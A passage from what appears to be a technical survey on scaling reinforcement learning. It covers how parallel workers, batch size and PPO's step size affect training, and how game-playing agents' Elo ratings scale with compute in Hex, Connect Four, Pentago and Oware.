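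The slow loss in A2C plausibly comes from larger batches, which grew from 80 transitions to 2,560 as copies were added and so allowed fewer updates for the same data. Stooke and Abbeel compared the update calculated from a full batch with the one calculated from half of it. In small batches, the updates from the two halves pointed in unrelated directions, so each half contributed something new. With 256 copies, the updates from the two halves agreed more, so the extra transitions were partly redundant.

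In Stooke and Abbeel's DQN experiments with a replay ratio of eight, learning was largely independent of the number of copies up to more than 200. In Ape-X, scores rose with the number of workers, but the amount of data also rose and the replay ratio fell. The two experiments suggest that the gain in Ape-X came from the extra data and the lower replay ratio, and that the number of simultaneous workers did little by itself. Stooke and Abbeel's experiment is the closest available to the matched test that Horgan and colleagues did not run, though it used a simpler algorithm.

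At larger scale, adding workers can shorten training but make learning less efficient per frame. In *SEED RL*, Espeholt, Marinier and colleagues (2019) moved all the network calculations to the learner's machine, so the workers ran only the environment. Going from 312 environments to 12,480 raised throughput about 32 times, from 74,000 frames a second to 2.4 million, with 32 times as many processor cores for the learner. Up to 1,560 environments, the system learned as much per frame as before. At 12,480 it reached good scores in less time, but its data efficiency was "heavily penalized". That run covered one task with a limited search for good settings, and its batch was eight times larger than in the run with 1,560 environments. The researchers found that larger batches made learning less efficient, and they suspect that the workers' experience in these tasks was not diverse enough.

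Faster software can also shorten training considerably. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) reports that *JaxGCRL*, a package for agents that learn to reach given goals, trained 22 times faster on one GPU than an earlier implementation of the same method, at more than 16,500 steps a second. The two versions used different physics simulators, which alone may make their scores differ slightly. The factor of 22 measures the gain from the new implementation, not the effect of adding workers.

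*DD-PPO* (2019) varied the length of training instead. Its agents learned to walk to given coordinates in a simulated scene, training for 2.5 billion steps on 64 GPUs in 2.75 days. Throughput per GPU barely fell, at about 14 million steps per day against 15 million in an earlier study with two GPUs. Performance did not level off before a billion steps, and *DD-PPO* concluded that earlier studies had stopped 10 to 100 times too soon. A comparison of worker counts at 75 million steps, where the earlier study ended, would have measured agents that were still improving.

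| System | Range | Speed-up or score | Total data held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorila, 2015 | 100 workers and 100 learners, against single-GPU DQN | DQN's score about 10 times sooner on most games | No |
| A3C, 2016 | 1 to 16 threads | 12.5 times faster; one-step Q-learning 24.1 times | No, fixed score |
| Evolution strategies, 2017 | 18 to 1,440 cores | About 66 times faster | No, fixed score |
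| Stooke and Abbeel, 2018 | 8 to 512 simulated copies; 1 to 8 GPUs | Scores mostly unchanged; A2C 6.4 times faster on 8 GPUs | Yes |
| IMPALA, 2018 | 1 and 8 learner GPUs | 7 times faster, same final score | Yes |
| SEED RL, 2019 | 312 to 12,480 environments | 32 times the throughput; worse learning per frame at the top | Yes, for the learning curves |
| DD-PPO, 2019 | 64 GPUs only | 2.5 billion steps in 2.75 days | No comparison of worker numbers |
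| OpenAI Five, 2019 | Batches of 123,000 and 983,000 steps | About 2.5 times faster | No, fixed skill rating |

### How well the small runs forecast the large ones

The published speed-ups allow a rough test of extrapolation. From one thread to eight, A3C's speed-up grew by a factor of 1.9 per doubling. Continuing at that rate predicts a speed-up of 13.1 at sixteen threads, and Mnih and colleagues measured 12.5, an error of about 5%. The same method predicts 31.5 for one-step Q-learning, but the measured speed-up was 24.1. The error is probably larger because one-step Q-learning's speed-up came partly from an improvement in learning, which did not keep growing at the same rate.

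Throughput is predictable until some part of the machine is fully busy. Stooke and Abbeel timed runs of 50 million steps on one, two, four and eight GPUs. A2C took 3.8, 2.2, 1.2 and 0.59 hours. Their version of Rainbow took 14.1, 8.6, 6.6 and 6.4 hours, so the last doubling saved only 0.2 hours. Adding simulated copies on the same hardware also has limits. On a 40-core server, going from 64 copies to 512 raised the sampling rate by only 21%. Engineers can find such limits in advance by timing each component separately, without training an agent.

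Nothing comparable exists for the final score. None of these experiments ran different numbers of workers until all the learning curves were flat. The best evidence is that, with the same amount of data, hundreds of workers do about as well as a few, and thousands can do worse. One-step methods are an exception, because the number of workers can change how much an agent learns from the same data, though nobody could have calculated the size of the change beforehand. Higher scores mostly came from training on more data, which extra workers generate sooner. A3C's median score on 57 Atari games rose from 68.2% of human performance after one day of training to 116.6% after four, using the same sixteen cores throughout.

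## Why do gains stall with thousands of parallel environments, and what restores them?

The distributed systems of the 2010s ran their environments on ordinary processor cores, so thousands of copies needed a cluster. Simulators that run on a GPU, such as Nvidia's Isaac Gym, advance thousands of robots at once and keep the policy network on the same chip, which avoids slow data transfers between processors. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) used such a simulator to train a four-legged robot to walk over stairs and rough ground in under 20 minutes. Earlier projects on walking over difficult ground had taken 12 to 120 hours. Once data could be generated this quickly, researchers found that adding environments eventually stopped helping and could even make the policy worse. Most of them used PPO, the on-policy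 method that Stooke and Abbeel ran with up to 512 copies, and much of the problem comes from how PPO divides its work.

### PPO's two loops

PPO works in rounds. In the outer loop, N environments each run the current policy for K steps, producing N × K transitions. In the inner loop, the learner goes through these transitions several times in minibatches, making one small update to the network per minibatch. Then the next round starts with new data.

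Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 robots for 24 steps per round, collecting 98,304 transitions each time. The learner split these into four minibatches of 24,576 and went through them five times, for 20 updates per round. After 1,500 rounds it had trained on 147 million transitions, equivalent to about 34 days of walking for a single robot.

Reusing the data is risky because the policy drifts away from the one that collected them, and PPO limits this drift. Let r be the probability that the new policy gives to a recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. PPO maximizes the average over the minibatch of

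min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" forces r into the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. Suppose that a worker in the corridor stepped right with probability 0.5 and that A is positive. The objective rises as the learner raises this probability to 0.6, where r is 1.2, and stays flat after that, so the learner gains nothing by going further. The next round starts from 0.6 and can go up to 0.72. The limit is a soft one, because a single large update can jump past it before the objective flattens.

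### How much data an update can use

Each update follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters improves the objective fastest. A single transition gives a noisy estimate of that direction, and averaging over more transitions reduces the noise. Suppose the true gradient has a squared length of 1 and one transition's estimate has a variance of 1,000. Averaging over B transitions cuts the variance to 1,000/B, so the noise is ten times the signal with a batch of 100, equal to it with a batch of 1,000, and a tenth of it with a batch of 10,000. By then the estimated direction is nearly right, and more data hardly improve it.

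In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) define a critical batch size, B_crit, above which larger batches save relatively few updates for the extra data they use. In their model, the number of updates needed to reach a given performance is proportional to 1 + B_crit/B, where B is the batch size. If B_crit is 1,000, increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 cuts updates by a factor of 5.5 and uses 1.8 times as much data. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts updates by a factor of only 1.8 and uses 5.5 times as much data.

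This model is useful for forecasting because engineers can measure the gradient noise without running the whole experiment. Across tasks whose critical batch sizes ranged from 20 to over 10 million, the measured noise predicted the critical size to within an order of magnitude. That is impressive over such a range but imprecise for planning a single run. If the estimate is 100,000 transitions and each robot takes 24 steps per round, the matching number of robots is about 4,200, but a threefold error in either direction would put it anywhere from 1,400 to 12,500. The noise can also change a lot during training, so a batch size that suits the early rounds may not suit the late ones.

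### Four thousand robots and a sharp drop

Rudin and colleagues varied the number of robots while keeping the amount of data per round fixed, so more robots meant shorter rollouts. They tested rounds of 49,152, 98,304 and 196,608 transitions with between 128 and 16,384 robots, and did five runs of 1,500 rounds for each combination. The policy chose an action 50 times per simulated second. For rounds of 98,304 transitions, the rollout lengths are as follows.

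| Robots | Steps per robot in each round | Simulated time per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 768 | 15 seconds |
| 1,024 | 96 | 1.9 seconds |
| 4,096 | 24 | 0.48 seconds |
| 16,384 | 6 | 0.12 seconds |

Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of robots up to about 4,000, and more slowly after that. Each extra robot sped up the simulation by less, and the updates didn't get any faster.

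The reward, by contrast, rose slowly as the number of robots increased, then dropped sharply once each robot's rollout became too short. Training went poorly with fewer than about 25 consecutive steps per robot, or half a second of movement. PPO calculates advantages from the rewards of several steps, and when the rollout ends too soon it has to rely on the network's own estimate of the later rewards. Rudin and colleagues attribute the gradually lower reward with fewer robots to the similarity of neighboring steps, which means that 128 robots with long rollouts supply less varied data than 1,024 robots with short ones.

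Part of this is easy to predict. If a robot needs 25 steps per round, a round of T transitions can support T/25 robots, which is about 2,000, 3,900 and 7,900 for the three sizes. The measured drop did move to higher numbers of robots as the rounds grew. But the 25-step requirement is specific to this task and control rate, and the researchers found it by trial. Larger rounds also take longer. The best policy came from 20,000 robots with 50 steps each, or a million transitions per round, but it took relatively long to train.

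How the training code handled time limits mattered about as much as some of the scaling choices. An attempt could last up to 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, which spanned about 40 rounds. The simulator stopped it at that limit even if the robot was walking well. Popular PPO implementations treated such a stop like a fall, after which no more rewards come, so the network was trained on a false target. Correcting this raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20%.

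### Beyond ten thousand environments

With off-policy learning, the problem is instead that adding environments replaces the data in the replay memory faster. Ten thousand environments refill a memory of a million transitions every 100 steps, so the data become almost as fresh as an on-policy learner's, and the advantage of reusing old experience might disappear. Horgan and colleagues had tested Ape-X with a few hundred workers. *Parallel Q-Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) took a related method to 16,384 environments on one workstation. Its system collects data, trains the network that rates actions, and trains the policy in three simultaneous processes, with fixed ratios between their speeds.

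The Parallel Q-Learning experiments compared different numbers of environments on a simple walking task and on Shadow Hand, where a robot hand turns a cube. On Shadow Hand, PPO did substantially worse with fewer environments, whereas Parallel Q-Learning did about equally well with every number except the smallest, 256. The size of the replay memory was not a serious obstacle either, since memories of 5, 10 and 20 million transitions led to similar final results and one of 1 million to a slightly worse result.

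The best settings changed with the number of environments. On Shadow Hand, four critic updates for each step taken by all the environments worked best with 2,048 or 4,096 environments, and twelve worked best with 8,192 or 16,384. These settings come to about 1,950, 980, 1,460 and 730 updates per million transitions, which doesn't look like a pattern that one could extend to 65,536 environments. Eight updates per step worked reasonably well at all four sizes, so a user would lose little by using eight throughout.

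Li and colleagues also tested a case that Horgan's group did not report, in which all environments explored with the same strength. Varying the strength of the random noise across environments led to learning as fast as, or faster than, each of four fixed strengths. Every environment contributed the same amount of data in this test, so varied exploration seems useful in itself, mostly because it removes the need to search for the right strength for each task.

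In *SAPG*, Singla, Agarwal and Pathak (2024) tested PPO on robot arms with many-jointed hands that had to grasp, throw or turn objects, usually with 24,576 parallel environments. PPO's final performance stopped improving beyond a certain batch size. Another method did better on the same tasks, so PPO's plateau was below the best possible performance.

One proposed explanation is that thousands of robots collect nearly the same data, because PPO draws each joint's movement at random from a bell curve and most draws fall near the middle. But the recorded actions must differ a good deal. An arm and hand have up to 23 joints, and if the draws are independent, only about one robot in 6,500 has all 23 within one standard deviation of the mean. The robots' behavior may still be much alike, because random deviations tend to cancel out over many steps.

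Their remedy, split and aggregate policy gradients (SAPG), divides the environments among several policies. With six policies, each would get 4,096 of the 24,576 environments. One policy is the leader and the rest are followers. Each follower learns from its own data and receives a different bonus for acting randomly, so that some try unusual actions while others refine what already works. The leader learns from its own data and an equal amount of the followers' data, which the learner weights by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, much as IMPALA corrects for outdated workers. Singla and colleagues report much higher final performance than PPO's, including on tasks where PPO never succeeded. A later test showed that the size of this advantage depends partly on how they set up PPO.

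### Many short rollouts or a few long ones

If duplicated or similar data are the problem, results should depend on how a round of a given size is split between environments and steps. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, using PPO on Atari-10, ten games that other researchers had chosen because scores on them reflect scores on the full set. They trained each configuration for 100 million steps in five runs with different random seeds. Running 128 environments for 8 steps did better than running 8 environments for 128 steps, although both give 1,024 transitions per round.

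Next they made the rounds larger while keeping the total at 100 million steps. Longer rollouts and more environments both helped, but adding environments helped more. Making eight passes over each round's data instead of the usual four lowered the scores, but doubling the number of environments fully reversed the drop.

This seems to conflict with Stooke and Abbeel's result that PPO's median score over 49 games fell somewhat with 128 copies. Mayor's group may have trained for longer than Stooke and Abbeel's 50 million steps, which could explain the difference, because larger rounds leave fewer rounds for the same data and so take longer to help. The two groups also used different implementations and settings, so run length is only a plausible explanation.

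The preference for short rollouts must have a limit, given the sharp drop with the walking robots. Eight steps of an Atari game cover 32 frames at the usual four frames per action, or about half a second. The robots' learning also broke down below about half a second. The match is probably a coincidence, but it suggests that 128 environments were not yet far beyond what PPO can handle on Atari.

Mayor and colleagues examined the networks to find out why more environments raised scores. With more environments, the networks' internal representations used more independent dimensions, fewer units went dormant (inactive on almost every input), the weights stayed smaller, and extreme gradient values were rarer. The workers also visited a wider range of game situations. These results fit the idea that varied data keep a network able to learn, but they don't establish that the changes in the networks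 caused the higher scores. One of their own experiments is evidence against that. With PQN, a Q-learning method that collects data in the same way as PPO, some of these measures improved mildly with more environments while the scores hardly changed. They suspect that PQN's different objective is responsible.

Environments can also produce uniform data because they all start together, as Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) describe in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps and each round covers 10. The first round contains only steps 1 to 10 from every environment, the second contains steps 11 to 20, and so on, until the eleventh round returns to the start. In any round, a thousand extra environments add more data from the same ten steps. The learner trains on the opening, then the middle, then the end, and tends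 to forget one part while training on another.

They fix this by moving the environments forward by different amounts before training starts, so that a tenth begin at step 1, a tenth at step 11 and so on. Every round then includes data from all parts of the task. The random starts that Stooke and Abbeel gave their Atari copies served a similar purpose.

Bharthulwar and colleagues tested staggered starts on a toy task, a chain of levels where the one correct action at each level earns a reward of 0.5 and any other action earns −0.5. Ordinary PPO got worse as the task grew longer relative to the rollouts, while PPO with staggered starts did well at every length. Starting each attempt at a slightly random level helped ordinary PPO only a little. Ordinary PPO did best when workers couldn't reach a level until they had mastered the previous one, presumably because the workers then spread out by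 themselves. On simulated robot tasks, staggering led to faster learning, better final policies and larger gains from adding environments. Part of the apparent limit on parallelism in tasks of this kind came from how researchers started their simulators.

### A policy that moves too far in each round

Some runs level off too low even when the data are varied. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole round of PPO, including data collection and all the small updates, as one large step of a noisy search. The step size is how far the policy changes in that round. The noise is the gap between what improves the objective on that round's data and what would actually raise the average return. If the steps are too large relative to the noise, the policy keeps jumping around a good solution instead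 of settling on it.

A search in one dimension behaves the same way. Suppose the goal is to find the lowest point of x², which is at 0. The slope at x is 2x, and each measurement of it has a random error of typical size 1. Each step subtracts the measured slope times a step size. With a step size of 0.5, the search lands about 0.5 away from the goal after one step and stays about that far away. With a step size of 0.05, it settles about 0.11 away but needs about 43 steps to get there from x = 10. If it keeps the step size of 0.5 but averages 100 measurements at each step, it ends up about 0.05 away. A learner in the same position can change its policy less in each round or collect more data before changing it.

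For most of their tests, Beukman and colleagues used 512 randomly generated two-dimensional robot bodies that had to move to a target, with five runs per setting. They controlled the step size with PPO-EWMA, a variant of PPO that Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman published in 2022. Ordinary PPO holds the new policy close to the one that collected the data, while PPO-EWMA holds it close to a moving average of recent networks. The researcher sets the average age of those networks, counted in updates. An older average holds the policy back more, which makes the steps smaller. The success rate rose quickly but levelled off too low when the average was young, and rose too slowly to get far within the training budget when it was very old.

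Their most convincing experiment took saved copies of agents that had stopped improving and continued training them with an older reference. The agents started to learn again at once and reached the level of agents that had used the older reference from the beginning. Agents that were doing well fell to the lower plateau when they continued with a younger reference. The stalled networks could therefore still learn, and their data were good enough to learn from. The stalled agents were also still changing their policies by large amounts in every round, which fits this explanation.

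Tuning the learning rate, which sets the size of the small updates inside a round, did not fix the problem. With a reference only eight updates old, the best learning rate still gave much worse results than a suitable reference did, and roughly the same learning rate was best regardless of the reference. More passes over the same data made the policy change more per round and made the plateau come earlier. Larger rounds had the opposite effect, and agents using them tolerated much larger policy changes. However, all agents in that last comparison ran the same number of rounds, so those with larger rounds also collected more data.

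Beukman and colleagues combine the two influences in one ratio, the number of transitions collected per unit of change in the policy. They measure the change with the KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. If a round of 524,288 transitions changes the policy by 0.01, the ratio is about 52 million. With eight times as many environments and half the change, it is 839 million, 16 times higher. Runs with a low ratio levelled off early, and runs with a high ratio learned too slowly to reach their maximum performance. The best ratio rose with the total training budget, so the setting that performs best in a short comparison can be the wrong one for a long run.

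Adding environments raises this ratio because each round contains more data, and because the policy's reference stays fixed for longer, so the policy changes less per transition.

### From 2,048 environments to a million

With more environments, each round collects more data. The learner can then use more minibatches of the same size, larger minibatches with the same learning rate, or larger minibatches with a learning rate that grows with the square root of their size. In the locomotion tests, the standard setting was 2,048 environments run for 256 steps each, split into 32 minibatches of 16,384 steps. With eight times as many environments, the learner can use 256 minibatches of 16,384 steps or 32 minibatches of 131,072, the latter with either the same learning rate or one about 2.8 times higher. Keeping the minibatch size fixed and making more updates proved the most reliable. Beukman and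 colleagues recommend larger minibatches only when the GPUs would otherwise be idle.

Beukman's group then applied this advice to the experiments in which PPO had saturated. Singla and colleagues had set the minibatch to four times the number of environments, or 98,304 transitions for 24,576 environments. The default for several Isaac Gym tasks is 16,384. For the arm-and-hand tasks, a round held 393,216 transitions, so the original setting made four updates per pass and the default makes 24. Beukman's group ran the original code for 10 billion steps, changing only the minibatch size. PPO improved greatly and made better use of extra environments. SAPG improved too, and the gap between them narrowed but did not close. So at least part of the saturation came from the minibatch size, and the rest may well come from the lack of variety that SAPG was meant to fix.

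Their largest experiment used Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics world that randomly generates small, medium and large tasks, and the agent has to do well on tasks it has not seen. The baseline, the best existing method for Kinetix, trains with PPO on tasks that the agent currently solves about half the time. With the standard 2,048 environments, its performance levelled off before 10 billion transitions and then got worse. With more environments, performance kept improving for much longer. The largest run used 1,048,576 environments on 128 GPUs, 512 times the standard number of environments, and was still improving after a trillion transitions. Adding environments helped most on the large tasks, while about 65,000 seemed to be enough for the small ones.

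At 256 steps per environment, the baseline collected about half a million transitions per round and took about 19,000 rounds to reach 10 billion. The large run collected 268 million per round and needed only about 3,700 rounds to reach a trillion. Its policy therefore changed far less often, and each change was based on 512 times as much data. In both runs the learner went through every transition eight times, so its work grew about a hundredfold along with the data. This experiment therefore provides some evidence about scaling compute, unlike the Ape-X experiment.

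The largest run did not follow the recommended recipe exactly. The recipe required 16,384 minibatches, but the existing code supported at most 8,192. The researchers used 1,024 minibatches, each 16 times the standard size, with a learning rate four times higher. A run with 8,192 minibatches learned slightly more per transition but took far longer, and the difference between the two runs shrank as training continued. Keeping the standard 32 minibatches gave much worse results on the tasks where it ran, and it ran out of GPU memory on the large tasks.

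Several smaller runs with 8,192 environments tested other explanations. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth avoided the early plateau but made training too slow to be useful. An older reference policy delayed the plateau and raised performance, which supports the step-size explanation. The million-environment run had also searched through more candidate tasks, but extra searching alone did not prevent the plateau. More varied data remains a rival explanation. Almost every environment in Kinetix runs a different task, so a million of them supply far more varied data than 2,048, and Beukman and colleagues name this as a further reason for the gains.

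They acknowledge that their analysis covers only tasks with frequent rewards, that they ran each Kinetix setting three times, and that they chose Kinetix partly because earlier methods were far from the best possible score. Their Shadow Hand result, in which extra environments also raised the final level, is preliminary. The Kinetix runs with fewer environments were stopped before a trillion transitions because finishing them would have taken too long, so their performance at that point is unknown. The baseline was getting worse when it ended, which makes a late recovery unlikely.

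They also point out that a learner can exactly imitate having more environments by storing several collections of data before training on them. This takes more storage and time but no extra simulators. If they are right, running a million workers at once has no special benefit, and the gains depend on how much varied data the learner sees before the policy changes. Stooke and Abbeel's DQN runs also suggest this.

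### A tuning error, or a new recipe for every task?

One can read these stalls as mistakes that researchers will learn to avoid. Staggered starts add almost no overhead, changing a single number restored PPO's performance on the robot-hand tasks, and agents that seemed to have reached their limit resumed learning as soon as the step size shrank. On this view, a plateau at 10,000 environments is weak evidence about what deep reinforcement learning can do with more data, and extrapolating from the flat part of the old curves would have given a badly wrong forecast for Kinetix.

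The less hopeful reading is that every setting needs its own recipe, found only by trial and error. The evidence for this reading is at least as broad as for the hopeful one. The walking robots needed about 25 steps per round, while the Atari agents did well with eight. Extra environments helped PPO on Atari but hardly helped PQN. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared 64 and 256 environments on maze tasks with the same total number of steps. The larger number generally did better, and the effect was strong enough that the benchmark recommends a number of environments for each task. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025) finds very few systematic studies of scaling in the field and notes that the main ones depend on particular environments or models.

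The two readings are compatible, because one concerns what is possible and the other what researchers can know in advance. The checkpoint test shows that a plateau is avoidable in a task where someone has already found it. It gives no way to calculate, before a long run, how many transitions per unit of policy change that run will need, only that the number should rise with the budget. The gradient noise gives a rough advance estimate of the useful batch size, but the formulas that others have since fitted for the best batch size are for off-policy methods. The Kinetix result supports the weakest of the three grades of predictability. Beukman and colleagues found that, with a sensible recipe, more environments and more compute raised the score until the small tasks needed no more, but they fitted no curve to this result.

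Tasks with rare rewards are the hardest case for the optimistic view, and none of the step-size experiments covered them. If no worker has reached a reward, averaging over more transitions makes the gradient more accurate but adds no information about where the reward is. Adding environments raises the chance that a worker finds it, as Mayor and colleagues also argue, but a thousand workers acting at random would still need decades to get through the forty-step corridor.

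## Does game-playing performance follow a smooth law as training compute grows?

Several researchers have trained agents of many sizes to look for a formula that links performance to compute. They first had to choose a measure of performance, and a game's own score is often a poor one.

### When skill rises steadily and the score does not

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, see no reason to expect a score like the one in StarPilot to rise smoothly as training compute grows. In this side-scrolling shooter, the player earns 1 point for destroying an enemy and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. The paper points out that an agent needs some ability to aim and dodge before it averages 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20.

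A simplified version shows how badly this can mislead a forecaster. Twenty enemies appear one at a time, and the agent fights a duel with each. It either destroys the enemy or loses, which ends the attempt. If it wins each duel with probability p, its average score is p + p² + … + p²⁰ + 10p²⁰. Suppose the share of duels it loses halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute (relative) | Duels lost | Average score |
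|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 20% | 4.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 15.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 21.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.25% | 25.3 |

The agent's skill improves at a steady rate, yet its score rises by 2.6 points with the first tenfold increase in compute, 6.7 with the third and 3.8 with the fifth. Someone who saw only the top three rows could reasonably conclude that the gain doubles each time and forecast a score of about 39 at 10,000 units of compute. The maximum is 30, and the agent actually gets 21.5. The share of duels lost would have given a much better forecast, but in most real games nobody knows which hidden quantity to look at.

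### Ratings from wins and losses

Two-player games have a natural substitute for the score, because agents can play each other. The Elo system, which chess players use, gives each player a rating r. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, the expected result of player i against player j is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected result of 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. A player's strength γ can be defined by r = 400 × log₁₀ γ, where r is the player's rating, and player i's expected result against player j is then γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). So if the rating rises by a fixed number of points with every tenfold increase in compute C, strength follows a power law, C^α, where α is that number of points divided by 400.

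Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 1,500 is uninformative without a reference player. Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings carry no information.

### Forecasting large Hex boards from small ones

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex because its difficulty is easy to adjust. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons.

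Jones used AlphaZero, which learns entirely from games against itself. A network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network trains on the search's choices, which makes the next search stronger. Jones's system typically played about 32,000 boards in parallel on one GPU. He also set the batch size to about 32,000 positions, after measuring the gradient noise on the largest boards.

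Jones saved 2,800 copies of the agents at various points in training and played them against one another. He set perfect play to a rating of zero, using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. For each board, he then took the best rating that any agent had reached with a given amount of compute. This best-so-far line, or frontier, starts flat at the level of random play, climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. On the climb, his fit is

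Elo = 510 × log₁₀(FLOPs) − 430 × (board width) − 4,400

By this formula, reaching perfect play takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs on an 8×8 board and about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ on a 9×9 board. Each time the board grows by one row and one column, the compute required rises about sevenfold.

Jones rounds the slope to 500 points per tenfold increase in compute and summarizes it as a rule that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. A slope of 500 points actually gives a 70% win rate, while two thirds corresponds to 400 points. A simple model could explain the rule. If each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins exactly two thirds of the time. Perhaps each agent has a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, and the one with the better best strategy wins. Jones considered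 the match between this model and the results a coincidence until other games showed the same thing.

Jones also tested extrapolation by fitting the formula only to boards up to a certain size and comparing its forecast with the frontiers on the larger boards. The forecasts were accurate, and the error shrank exponentially as he added more small boards to the fit. This goes beyond extending a curve to more compute, because the task also got harder. However, he chose the shape of the formula after trying several others, presumably having seen the results for all the boards, and he stopped at 9×9 because MoHex cannot supply perfect play beyond that. He also thought that the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

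More search during play can make up for less training. Jones normally let agents search 64 positions per move, but he also tested budgets from 1 to 512. On the 9×9 board, an agent with ten times the training could keep the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search. Because a rating depends on both the network and its search budget, a law relating rating to training compute holds only if the search budget stays fixed.

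### Connect Four, Pentago and two games that broke the trend

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four, where players try to line up four tokens, and Pentago, where they try to line up five and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They trained every configuration six times and rated 1,326 agents on Connect Four and 714 on Pentago. Among agents trained until they stopped improving, playing strength rose as a power of the number of network parameters, with an exponent of 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. Among agents of the best size for their compute budget, strength rose as the 0.55 power of compute in both games. These exponents mean that a tenfold larger network adds about 350 rating points and a tenfold larger compute budget adds about 220. Both trends continued until the agents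 were nearly as good as a program that plays Connect Four perfectly and one that plays Pentago almost perfectly.

Neumann and Gros suggest that whole classes of games might share exponents, because the exponents for Connect Four and Pentago agree closely even though the games are quite different. However, they calculate an exponent of about 1.3 for Hex, and say the type of game or the design of the networks might explain the difference. With an exponent of 0.55, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins 59% of games, so the two-thirds rule does not hold for Connect Four or Pentago.

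Almost all the compute in these experiments went into playing games. The network made about 2,000 forward passes for each backward pass, because the search ran it up to 300 times per move. With AlphaZero, unlike Ape-X, generating more games is therefore nearly the same as using more compute.

If strength grows as N^0.88 and also as C^0.55, then the best network size N grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or C^0.62. Neumann and Gros found that this rule fitted the sizes of their best agents well once they had adjusted a single constant. Because this comparison used the same runs as the original fits, it checks that the fits are consistent with each other but doesn't test predictions for larger runs. Neumann and Gros also extended the rule to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the programs that mastered Go and chess, and found that these used networks up to a hundred times smaller than it recommends for their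 training compute. Nobody trained the larger networks to test this recommendation, and the original programs used a different kind of network on much larger games. A smaller network also chooses its moves faster.

The results were weaker in a third game, Oware, in which players capture seeds from one another's pits. The exponents were lower (0.75 for network size and 0.37 for compute), and the largest networks played worse than the medium-sized ones. Neumann and Gros first blamed the format in which the network received the board, but in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) they found the same reversal in Checkers, where ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. The Oware agents whose ratings fell had not reached perfect play, since agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

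Neumann and Gros base their explanation on how often each position occurs. In Connect Four, the board fills up, so late positions vary widely and each one is rare. In Oware and Checkers, pieces leave the board, and many games pass through the same few nearly empty positions. The larger Oware networks predicted outcomes better from these late positions but worse from openings. This hurts play because a search can solve most endings without the network's help. During training, the largest network got better at openings and then got worse again, and Neumann and Gros suspect that it forgot what it had learned about them. They report that removing the late turns from the training data did not fix the problem, so their explanation is incomplete.

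Even with the right measure of performance, a line fitted to the small Oware networks would have predicted gains for larger networks that in fact did worse. The compute frontier in Oware still followed a straight line because it includes only the best results, which left out the large networks that failed. A frontier can therefore look smooth even after a particular way of scaling up has stopped working.

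### Compute as its own yardstick

Most reinforcement learning tasks have no opponent, so they have no obvious Elo rating. Hilton and colleagues proposed a measure for these tasks called intrinsic performance. It uses a family of networks that differ only in size and are all trained the same way. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute that any network in the family needs to reach the agent's average score.

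Suppose that in the simplified shooter, an agent needs at least 100 units of compute to average 9.1 points. An agent whose network is too small may need 300 units to reach that score. Its intrinsic performance is still 100, and the other 200 units were wasted. For an agent with a network of the ideal size, intrinsic performance equals the compute used to train it.

The curve of best results against compute is therefore smooth by construction. The best agent trained with 100 units of compute has an intrinsic performance of 100, the best trained with 1,000 units has 1,000, and the frontier is a straight diagonal line for every game. Squaring all the scores would not change the line, because only their order matters. For the same reason, the line cannot be used to forecast a score. An ideal run with a million units has an intrinsic performance of a million, whether it averages 26 points or 29.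 Hilton and colleagues say that their law cannot be extrapolated to levels of performance that no agent has yet reached, unless the game also has its own natural measure of performance.

The method does show how agents away from the diagonal behave. Let N be the number of network parameters, E the number of transitions collected and I the intrinsic performance. The fitted law is

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b

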